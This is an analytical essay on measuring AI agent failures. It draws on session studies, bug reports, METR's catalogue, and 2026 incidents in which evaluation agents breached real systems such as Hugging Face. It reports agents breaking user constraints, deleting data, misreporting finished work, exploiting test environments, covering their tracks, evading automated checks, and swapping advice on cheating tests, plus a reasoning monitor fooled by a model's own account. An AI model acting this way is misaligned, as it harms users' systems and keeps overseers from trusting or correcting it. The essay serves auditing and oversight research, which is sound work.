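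They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected side effects of medicines. The comparison is a good one, but it also suggests a weakness, because publicity can increase reports. Side-effect reports in New Zealand rose sharply while the venlafaxine story was on television. It is unknown whether the same happened with agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also released new models in February, so the timing is consistent with a real change in agents' use or behaviour too.

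The researchers wrote in their scoring instructions that scores of 7 to 9 should reliably indicate trends. They could have tested the trend on these best-supported cases alone, but only 30 incidents in five months scored that high, too few to support much of a conclusion. The 4.9-fold increase is therefore based mainly on cases that scored 5 or 6.

### The figures for summer 2026

Daily News reports 306 incidents for July 2026, up 93.67% from June, which implies 158 in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) presented July as a record.

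The record is less impressive next to the first study, which found 10 incidents a day from 9 February to 12 March. July had 9.9 a day, and June had only 5.3. July may still have the highest total of any calendar month, because the earlier peak was split between February and March. But if the Observatory's method stayed the same, the daily rate roughly halved and then nearly doubled within five months. Changes in attention or use could explain that at least as easily as a steadily growing tendency to defy users.

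News reports also differ on the total. Eastern Eye reported that the Observatory recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. Daily News put the total at 1,664 by August, without limiting it to incidents from that year. Both could be right if Eastern Eye's figure counts incidents by when they were recorded, because the Observatory began work in February 2026 and recorded even its 2025 cases after that.

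The 1,664 incidents may include all 698 from the first study, or only incidents that happened in 2026. In the first case, the Observatory must have found about 6.9 a day from mid-March to the end of July. In the second, it must have found between 7.3 and 9.5 a day. Both rates are plausible given the known rates for March, June and July, so arithmetic does not settle which reading is right. It is safer to treat the figure as a running total since October 2025, because dividing it by the months of 2026 could exaggerate the year's rate.

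CLTR considers its figures an underestimate because they include only what people post on X, and the true total is very likely higher. But according to Eastern Eye, most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI at work, so the count could rise or fall considerably with how many developers use agents and how many of them post on X.

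## What do agents get wrong when whole sessions are examined?

A post on X describes one session that went wrong and leaves out the sessions that went well. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and then looked for failures.

Most of the sessions, 14,789, came from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's conversations with a coding agent as files in the project. Some developers publish these files along with their code, and the researchers searched GitHub for them in April 2026. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who agreed to make them public. The oldest sessions date from September 2024. About 60% took place in code editors such as Cursor, where developers tend to work closely with the agent. The rest were at the command line, mostly in Claude Code,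 where developers tend to hand over larger jobs.

### Failures that a developer objected to

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or complained. In one session, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. The misunderstanding became visible when the developer asked how to get to the next page.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted 29,896 possible failures, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it rejected nearly half of them, leaving 16,118. In many of the rejected cases, GPT-5.4 had criticized work that the developer had not objected to. In others, it had marked as skipped a step that the agent could have done outside the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

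Tang and colleagues found about 13 breakdowns per hundred user messages in editors and 5 per hundred at the command line. These rates depend heavily on the method. Baumann and colleagues, who collected SWE-chat, had reported that users pushed back in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues required more evidence and counted each breakdown once, however often the developer complained about it, which probably explains some of the difference.

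They sorted the episodes into seven forms. An episode can have more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Form | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a developer's constraint | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreading what the developer wants | Building endless scrolling instead of pages | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
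| Reporting its own work inaccurately | Declaring a feature complete when it crashes | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writing faulty code | Adding a test that expects the wrong year | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosing the project | Blaming old settings for errors in the current code | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | Changing a slide when asked why it looks wrong | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
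| Bungling a command | Using syntax that the system doesn't accept | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Tang and colleagues call all of these "misalignment". In AI safety, the word usually suggests a system with the wrong goals, but they also use it for buggy code and vague requests that the agent misunderstood. Their category is therefore much broader than disposition failure, and it would be wrong to quote the 16,118 episodes as cases of defiance.

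### How many were disposition failures?

Tang and colleagues also assigned each episode one or two causes. The last column of the next table maps these causes to competence and disposition, categories that the researchers did not use.

| Cause according to Tang and colleagues | Share | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.5% | Undetermined |
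| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.9% | Undetermined |
| The instruction was vague or inconsistent | 15.4% | Competence |
| The agent acted before it had enough information | 11.1% | Competence |
| The agent expanded the task | 9.5% | Undetermined |
| The agent lost earlier context | 4.3% | Competence |
| The agent's usual practice overrode an explicit constraint | 2.4% | Possibly disposition |

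Lost context is the only category that is easy to classify, since an agent can't defy an instruction it no longer has. Acting too soon could be a habit, but an agent that does so isn't necessarily defying a limit it understood. An agent that expands a task may have misread the request or tend to overreach. Even the last row is mixed. One agent added checks to a script after the developer had asked for minimal code, which could be a disposition failure. Another refused to use an available model because its own knowledge was out of date, which looks like ignorance.

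The largest cause is the hardest to classify, because a conversation log doesn't show whether the model still had the instruction when it acted. Tang and colleagues treat this cause as a residual category for violations that none of their more specific causes explain.

The researchers' own example of a broken constraint is ambiguous. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the cloud configuration, which destroyed existing user data, and then proposed changes that would have deleted the user database again. The researchers say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible. That failure is quite different from breaking an order it had understood. After two furious, obscene messages from the developer, the agent wrote that it needed to "STOP touching" the configuration. If the developer had posted the exchange on X,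 readers could easily have taken it for another confession of defiance.

The three competence causes add up to about 31% and the others to about 75%, with some overlap. Disposition failures could therefore make up anywhere from almost none to three-quarters of the episodes. Labelling mistakes add uncertainty. GPT-5.4 matched the two experts' final decision about the cause in 72% of the episodes they checked, and the experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65%.

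Inaccurate reports are just as hard to classify. In one case, a developer asked an agent to verify that a task was finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the developer immediately ran into an error because a database column was missing. The agent may have checked badly or falsely claimed to have checked. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause in 48% of the episodes involving inaccurate reports.

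### Most failures wasted time

In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was extra work for the developer or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,900 sessions. The well-known incidents are much more like these 11 than like the other 16,107.

The 0.07% figure is less certain than it looks, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about severity only 64% of the time. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the two models often disagreed about whether a case was wasted effort or reversible damage. The researchers report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% with both models, but 2% is almost 30 times 0.07%.

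In most of the 11 serious episodes, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. If serious damage and crossed limits generally go together, journalists who choose cases only for their severity will still report a disproportionate number that look like defiance. Eleven episodes are too few to establish this, but they give some reason to doubt that selecting for severity leaves the mix of causes unchanged.

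Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. In 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. Agents may correct themselves more often than this, because a mistake that an agent fixes before anyone complains would usually not be in the sample.

### Fewer failures, but a larger share of broken constraints

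From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of failures per user message fell. Misdiagnoses, overreach and faulty code came to make up a smaller share of failures, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports came to make up a larger share. This is some evidence against the view that agents' failures are ordinary errors that will disappear as the models improve.

Constraint violations can make up a larger share of an agent's mistakes even as they become less frequent. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 12 mistakes per hundred messages, four of which are constraint violations. A year later it makes six, three of which are violations. The share has risen from a third to a half, but the rate of violations has fallen by a quarter.

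Similarly, broken constraints are a larger share of failures at the command line than in editors, but they occur less often per message. Multiplying the shares by the overall failure rates gives about 2.5 per hundred messages at the command line and 4.3 in editors. However, one message at the command line often starts a longer job, so the rate per hour of the agent's work may not be lower.

The shift towards the command line could also have produced some of the trends, because most command-line sessions are recent. Tang and colleagues therefore analysed the shares in each setting separately. The share of broken constraints still rose significantly in both. The share of inaccurate reports also rose in both, but neither increase was still significant, so the evidence for that trend is weaker. Tang and colleagues give no separate trends for the overall failure rate, which may have fallen partly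 because command-line sessions have fewer failures per message.

The researchers suggest that training rewards working code and finished tasks more than keeping to a developer's constraints or reporting honestly. If so, agents' programming skill may have improved faster than their obedience. A trained preference for finishing the job over respecting a known limit would be a disposition, though a much less dramatic one than scheming. Another possibility is that developers now give agents longer jobs with more rules, and so more opportunities to break one.

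### What developers report as bugs

Developers also report agent failures on the public issue trackers of the tools they use. Like posts on X, these reports begin with complaints, but developers usually file them to get something fixed rather than to attract an audience. For *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), Zhang, Uddin and colleagues manually classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that the projects had closed by December 2025. The most common causes were problems in connecting to other services (21.4%) and in configuration (15.9%). The researchers traced 10.0% to the AI's own behaviour, including 3.8% in which the model failed to follow instructions.

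These figures make agent failures look mundane, partly because of how bugs were defined. Zhang and colleagues counted a wrong output or misread instruction as a bug only if the tool produced it consistently, and they add that users rarely report one-off errors. A developer whose agent ignores a rule once will probably repeat the rule rather than file a report.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, got a very different result from similar material. They used votes from three language models to filter 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 safety failures, each of which could belong to several categories. Of these, 221 involved a violated constraint or instruction, 134 a destructive operation, 100 an agent getting around access controls and 89 forgotten context.

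The reviewers had removed setup errors and bugs with no operational impact, so the remaining cases were bound to look more serious. They also labelled 86 cases "deception", but Al Hasan and Biswas explain that the label describes the agent's output, not its intent. In one case, an agent said it had reverted an unauthorised change that was still in place.

The frequency of broken instructions therefore depends mainly on which cases a study counts.

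| Who measured it | How they found the failures | Broken instructions or constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | A model looked for developers' objections in 20,574 sessions | 38.3% of 16,118 episodes |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Models and then people screened 16,586 issues | 40.4% of 547 safety failures, or 1.3% of all the issues |
| Zhang and colleagues | People reviewed closed bug reports | 3.8% of 3,864 bugs |

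The first two percentages are probably similar by coincidence, since the failures are mostly wasted effort in one group and mostly safety problems in the other. None of the three percentages is a rate of disobedience per session.

Labels such as "unauthorised" can also conceal ordinary faults. *Impossible to hide secret* (2026) examined developers' reports of security and privacy problems in 16 AI coding tools and classed 43.1% of them as unauthorised file operations. In one example, a user of the coding agent Cline reported that files could disappear when a request to the model got stuck. Nobody had authorised the deletion, but it sounds like a fault in the software around the model rather than a deliberate deletion by the model.

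### Is the public record's mix different?

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) provides a rough comparison with the public record. It catalogues 199 agent incidents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. An adversary played a part in 109 of them, for example by hiding malicious instructions in text the agent would read. Attacks aren't among Tang and colleagues' seven forms, so any comparison should leave these incidents out.

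The catalogue contains 27 cases of overreach, in which agents went beyond the scope of their task, and 25 of agents acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or database. The second group includes the loss of the DataTalks.Club platform. Tang and colleagues found overreach in 10.2% of episodes and bungled commands, some of which had the wrong target, in 2.9%. If these figures are taken at face value, overreach is more common relative to such errors in ordinary sessions than in the catalogue, which is the opposite of what we would expect if publicity favoured defiance.

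But the categories are too different to support that conclusion. Overreach in the sessions includes small annoyances, such as the unwanted change to a slide, that would never appear in a catalogue of incidents. Comparing severity is safer, because damage that is hard to reverse is rare in the sessions and common among famous cases, and no plausible change in the definitions would remove that difference.

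### Failures that nobody objected to

Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a constraint or overreaches, but may quietly fix a small coding error in the editor. Their sample may therefore share the bias that people suspect in the public record, though probably to a lesser degree.

If developers complained about a hypothetical 80% of broken constraints but only 20% of faulty code, faulty code would be almost twice as common as broken constraints, even though the study found it less than half as often. Baumann and colleagues found that only 44% of the code agents wrote in SWE-chat remained in the final version. Developers therefore discard or replace a lot of it, though they may have good reasons to do that even when the code works.

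Users can't object to a failure they haven't noticed. In a case described by Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and gave no warning, so the developer would have looked satisfied in a study of the session log alone. The developer discovered the problem six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

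Tests with known correct outcomes can reveal some of these unnoticed failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gave coding agents tasks and checked what else they changed. Agents made unintended changes to code in up to 59% of cases and modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, often while appearing to have completed the work. These are the benchmark's highest rates, so they don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

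Reports of damaged files, by contrast, make failures seem easy to notice, because most harm that nobody notices would go unreported. In the cases where *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) could establish when the user noticed the harm, users noticed immediately in 83% and later in 10%. They never noticed in the remaining 8%, which are known only because security researchers reported them.

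Tang and colleagues' sample also lacks private company work, since it covers only developers willing to publish their conversations. Companies may have stricter permissions and better reviews, but they also have more valuable systems for an agent to damage. It isn't clear whether their failure rates would be higher or lower.

### What developers could count

The companies that provide agents are better placed to calculate rates, because they can record use whether or not anyone complains. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will comply with its harassment policy even without its other safeguards, which implies one violation in about 2,100 outputs. OpenAI based the estimate on the kinds of conversations people had with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking.

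OpenAI measured its own model, and the figure covers what the model writes rather than what an agent does. But it has a proper denominator, so a developer could use the same approach to estimate how many sessions in a million include a deletion the user did not want.

The definitions would still need care, because needless requests for confirmation could count as deception in one company's figures and as disobedience in another's. OpenAI's tests for deceptive behaviour include one for requesting unnecessary confirmations, while Tang and colleagues count an agent as breaking a constraint if it keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop.

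### How to audit a random sample

A random audit would select sessions by chance from all those an agent handled during some period, including private ones. Neither the user nor the agent's developer should be able to choose which are examined. The sample should cover many different projects, because failures cluster within projects. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions contained a failure if the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 34% otherwise. A thousand sessions from ten companies would therefore be much less informative than a thousand from a thousand companies.

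Without waiting for a complaint, the auditors should compare the request with what the agent changed, rerun its tests and check its claims against the log. They should review some sessions again after several months, when an oversized cloud bill or an accounting error might have appeared. To calculate failure rates, they should also record how many actions each agent took and whether it had permission to delete anything important.

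For each failure, they would then look for the cause before reading the agent's apology, using the text that the software sent to the model and, where necessary, reruns like those described earlier. That text should include the results of the agent's commands, since Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to fix a bug because the software doesn't show it all the error messages. Two reviewers should judge the cause separately, and they should be allowed to answer "undetermined".

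Finding rare failures requires large samples. If hard-to-reverse damage occurs in one session in 1,900, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 59% chance of containing none. Auditors could deliberately include more long sessions with broad permissions, as long as they corrected for this when calculating the overall rate. They could also have a model screen many more sessions, but they would have to read some of the sessions it did not flag.

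In an invented example, a model screens 100,000 sessions and flags 2,000, in which reviewers find 100 disposition failures. The reviewers also read a random 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged sessions and find three. At that rate, the unflagged sessions would contain about 294 more, nearly three times as many as the flagged ones. Because this estimate rests on only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 860, and the reviewers would need to read more unflagged sessions before publishing a rate.

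An audit would also make it possible to measure selection in the public record. In the earlier example of a thousand invented failures, there were 19 competence failures for every disposition failure, but only 2.3 for every one in the record. An auditor who knew the first ratio and had correctly classified the recorded cases could divide 19 by 2.3 and conclude that disposition failures were about eight times as likely to be reported as competence failures.

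## Are serious disposition failures missing from the record too?

The best objection to the idea that the public record exaggerates defiance is that auditors can classify only the failures somebody spots. An agent that breaks a rule and hides it well leaves no confession, no angry post and perhaps nothing odd in the log. These hidden cases may be worse than the ones on record.

### Fifty failures that nobody noticed

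In the invented example of 1,000 failures, 50 were disposition failures, and ten of those were among the 33 cases in the record. Suppose there were also 50 disposition failures that nobody noticed. There would then be 100 disposition failures out of 1,050, so their true share would rise from 5% to about 9.5%. The record would stay the same, because nobody can report a failure that nobody noticed.

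Disposition failures still make up 30% of the record, about three times their true share. But the record now includes only ten of 100 such failures, instead of ten of 50, so it both overrepresents and undercounts them.

The record's 30% would match the true share only if about 360 disposition failures went unnoticed, or seven for every one that somebody noticed. Nobody can rule that out, but it is a much stronger claim than that some cases stay hidden. People also overlook ordinary errors, and if another 950 competence failures went unnoticed, the true share of disposition failures would fall back to 5%.

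These shares count every failure equally, but one hidden break-in could matter more than hundreds of wrong monthly totals. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for people who find the record reassuring than for people who think its proportions are wrong.

A failure can also stay hidden when the agent does nothing to conceal it. In 2026, several serious cases stayed out of public view for months because nobody had read the logs, or because a company knew and said nothing.

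### How long the laboratories' cases took to come out

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, usually in simulated networks that should have no connection to outside targets. In 2026, agents from several companies reached other people's real systems during such tests. Another group of OpenAI's agents took over a public website.

| Case | When it happened | Who discovered it, and when | How it became public |
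|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July, with related behaviour from May | OpenAI staff saw early signs in late May; Hugging Face caught the break-in in July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI identified itself on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | From May, for about two months | OpenAI, reportedly weeks before September; outside researchers in late August | Reuters reported it on 4 September |
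| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic announced them on 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic announced it on 9 September |
| Google's three cases | May | The testing company, which told Google in late July | Google confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |

When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced the attack, it did not know whose agent had broken in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had also noticed unusual activity. But Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, inferred from an OpenAI conference talk that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face.

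OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. The public found out because Hugging Face had good defences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that Hugging Face uses AI to defend itself and that other organisations might have had more trouble detecting an intrusion.

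The agents on the German wiki hardly hid. They made more than 15,000 edits to a public site for programmers, exchanging advice on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests and mask their behaviour. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters report, says two researchers found the edits while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity.

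Reuters' unnamed sources said OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It did not say what it had known or when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*).

Anthropic looked for similar cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

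The review also missed a case from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reports finding no other case of similar or worse severity. The size of the search makes that result informative. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, so it could easily have missed other kinds of misconduct.

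Google told the three affected companies and the federal authorities, but not the public. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* says this was because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised that a target was real. If other companies follow the same policy, they will announce incidents in which an agent carried on but not those in which it stopped. Company disclosures would then exaggerate defiance, even while many incidents stayed secret.

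Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran the tests in both Google's and Anthropic's cases. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company would not say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Irregular later said that it had already told Google.

Such delays are common even among disclosed incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. That figure leaves out incidents that are still secret, so it probably understates the usual delay. Because of these delays, counts for the most recent months will be too low.

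The public learned of the cases in the table from a victim, outside researchers, journalists and one company's search of its own logs, not from any agent's confession.

### Did these agents defy anyone?

An unauthorised action in a badly configured test is not necessarily a disposition failure. Irregular had built its exercises around an invented company, but the company's name matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic had told its models in their instructions that they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is the practice target has made a factual error caused by the people who set up the test.

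*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the public mistook one supplier's problem for four separate losses of control. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also blames a configuration error rather than models subverting safeguards. The count depends heavily on how the cases are grouped. Anthropic's cases alone can be counted as four incidents or seven test runs, while Irregular describes the cases at all four companies as one issue.

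The configuration error explains why the models could reach real systems, but not what they did once there were signs that the systems were real. Google says Gemini stopped, and does not consider the cases misalignment. If that is accurate, the cases look like competence failures at most. But Google has not said which Gemini model was involved, so outsiders have little to check.

In July, Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model discounts evidence that it should stop, and partly to recklessness.

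The new view rests partly on reruns like those described earlier, in which Anthropic changed the evidence in front of the models.

- Claude Mythos 5 had insisted that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic made it clearer that they were not, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
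- An internal research model had stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns it continued, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Mythos 5 is the best candidate for a disposition failure, since correcting its supposed mistake changed its behavior so little. Opus 4.7 seems to have combined a wrong assumption with too weak a tendency to check it. Anthropic ran these experiments itself and has asked METR to investigate independently. Still, it has little reason to invent a less flattering explanation than the one it had already published.

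In the Mythos 5 case, the model's own account led to reckless behaviour being mislabelled as an innocent mistake, the opposite of what happens with a false confession of defiance. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the case, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence, so a serious failure can evidently escape a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to hide it.

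The configuration error does not explain the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's test environment was not meant to give the models open internet access and, by the company's account, did not do so directly. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI said at first that its models were only pursuing the test problem. But an agent without malice can still break a limit it understands.

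By August, OpenAI saw the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which would make the behaviour partly a learned tendency.

In the Hugging Face case, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research also found that the agents often tried to cover their tracks, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The agents put more effort into evading automated checks than into avoiding people. However, Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their findings do not cover the earlier weeks in which the behaviour developed.

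OpenAI has called the wiki case misalignment too. Nolan explains the term as an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, which is broad enough to include misunderstandings. But advice on masking one's behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, so at least part of this case looks like a disposition failure.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026 in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions). According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the collection began with an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

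| Source | Incidents | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases of cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | METR took every incident described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | METR took every incident described in enough detail |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' abilities and risks, supplied 21 of the 24 incidents from public documents. OpenAI's public documents supplied the other three, and Google's and Meta's supplied none. These counts don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models.

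Suppose two developers each catch 100 similar incidents in a year. One describes 20 of them in detail and the other describes two. The more open developer looks ten times worse in any catalogue built from public documents. If customers and politicians punish it for this, it may well disclose less in its next system card.

The same problem affects comparisons between Anthropic's own models. Thirteen of the incidents come from the system card for Mythos Preview, seven from the card for Opus 4.7 and one from the card for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have behaved worse, but Anthropic may also have used it more, watched it more closely or written about it at greater length.

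METR's choice of interesting cases also affects the mix. It judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, then picked from these after what it calls a quick and ad hoc review. For example, if 10 of 100 cheating agents tried to hide what they did, and METR found all ten interesting and added eight others, concealment would appear in 56% of the selected cases but only 10% of all cases. METR reports that 25 of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, but we can't infer from this what proportion of overreaching agents also deceive.

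The catalogue cannot give the ratio of defiance to error either, since METR leaves out agents that merely blundered.

In five of the catalogue's 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is mildly reassuring about these incidents, but a developer could hardly have described one whose traces an agent had successfully erased, so the catalogue would probably omit it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

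### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws could in principle reveal failures that companies would rather keep quiet. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main reporting duties as they stood in May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Must the report be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | No |
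| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | No |

Reports under Article 73 go to national authorities, and those under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a duty to combine them. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, which will probably delay reports about those systems.

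The wiki case shows how little the public may learn from such a report. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it one, but would not say when. According to Nolan, Article 55 sets a deadline of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, while The Next Web says only that reports are due "without undue delay". Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met either standard. Most of what they know about the incident comes from the researchers and Reuters.

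Article 55 may also not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web points out that its duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype. OpenAI may still have had to report that case, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover the OpenAI incidents. Both state laws mention loss of control, but whether they cover an incident depends largely on how they define the term and how much harm they require. OpenAI said in September that it was developing a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment. Johnston would prefer broader laws.

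These laws would miss nearly all ordinary agent errors. Even Jer Crane probably would not have had to report the deleted PocketOS database, because Article 55 applies to the companies that provide models, not to their customers, and a coding agent at a car-rental software firm is unlikely to count as a high-risk system.

If authorities began publishing the reports they receive, the public record would gain severe cases and almost no ordinary ones. Many of the new cases would also look like defiance, because the American laws single out loss of control.

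## What can incident counts show about AI as a normal technology?

Even if a record gained severe cases and almost no ordinary ones, that might not count against the view that AI is a normal technology, because Narayanan and Kapoor make few claims about how often AI systems fail. Their view concerns how fast people adopt AI, who controls it and how well society copes when it goes wrong.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

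*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, because companies have to build products, test them and reorganise work around them. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, and the gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences.

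"AI as Normal Technology" rejects both trusting the model to behave and having a person approve its every action. Companies can instead audit and monitor a system, give it only the permissions it needs, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Several of the famous deletions, including the one at PocketOS, happened where such measures were missing.

They also think that safety depends heavily on how people deploy a model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so the main defences have to be outside the model, such as in email filters and browsers. They say the same of defences against misalignment, which is when an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Some harm will still get through, so they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover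 from it.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the writer Derek Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay. Thompson accepted their account of slow economic change but not their account of risk. They replied that the two accounts rest on different arguments. Slow adoption limits the effect on jobs, but it does not protect anyone from misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. Protection from misuse depends on resilience and on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They conceded that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, so this part of their view describes what institutions could do more than what they have done.

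In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the AI Incident Database valuable but warn that its entries reflect the "selective and biased process" by which incidents become news. They do not base their argument on incident counts, and their warning applies equally to counts that seem to support it.

Some criticism of the view has little to do with incidents. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, attributes the essay's continued popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence against the view.

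### When does a count favour one view?

The main rival to the normal-technology thesis is the view that people are likely to lose control of increasingly capable AI systems. A count of incidents favours one of these views only if that view made the count more probable. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the count if AI is a normal technology ÷ probability of the count if people are losing control

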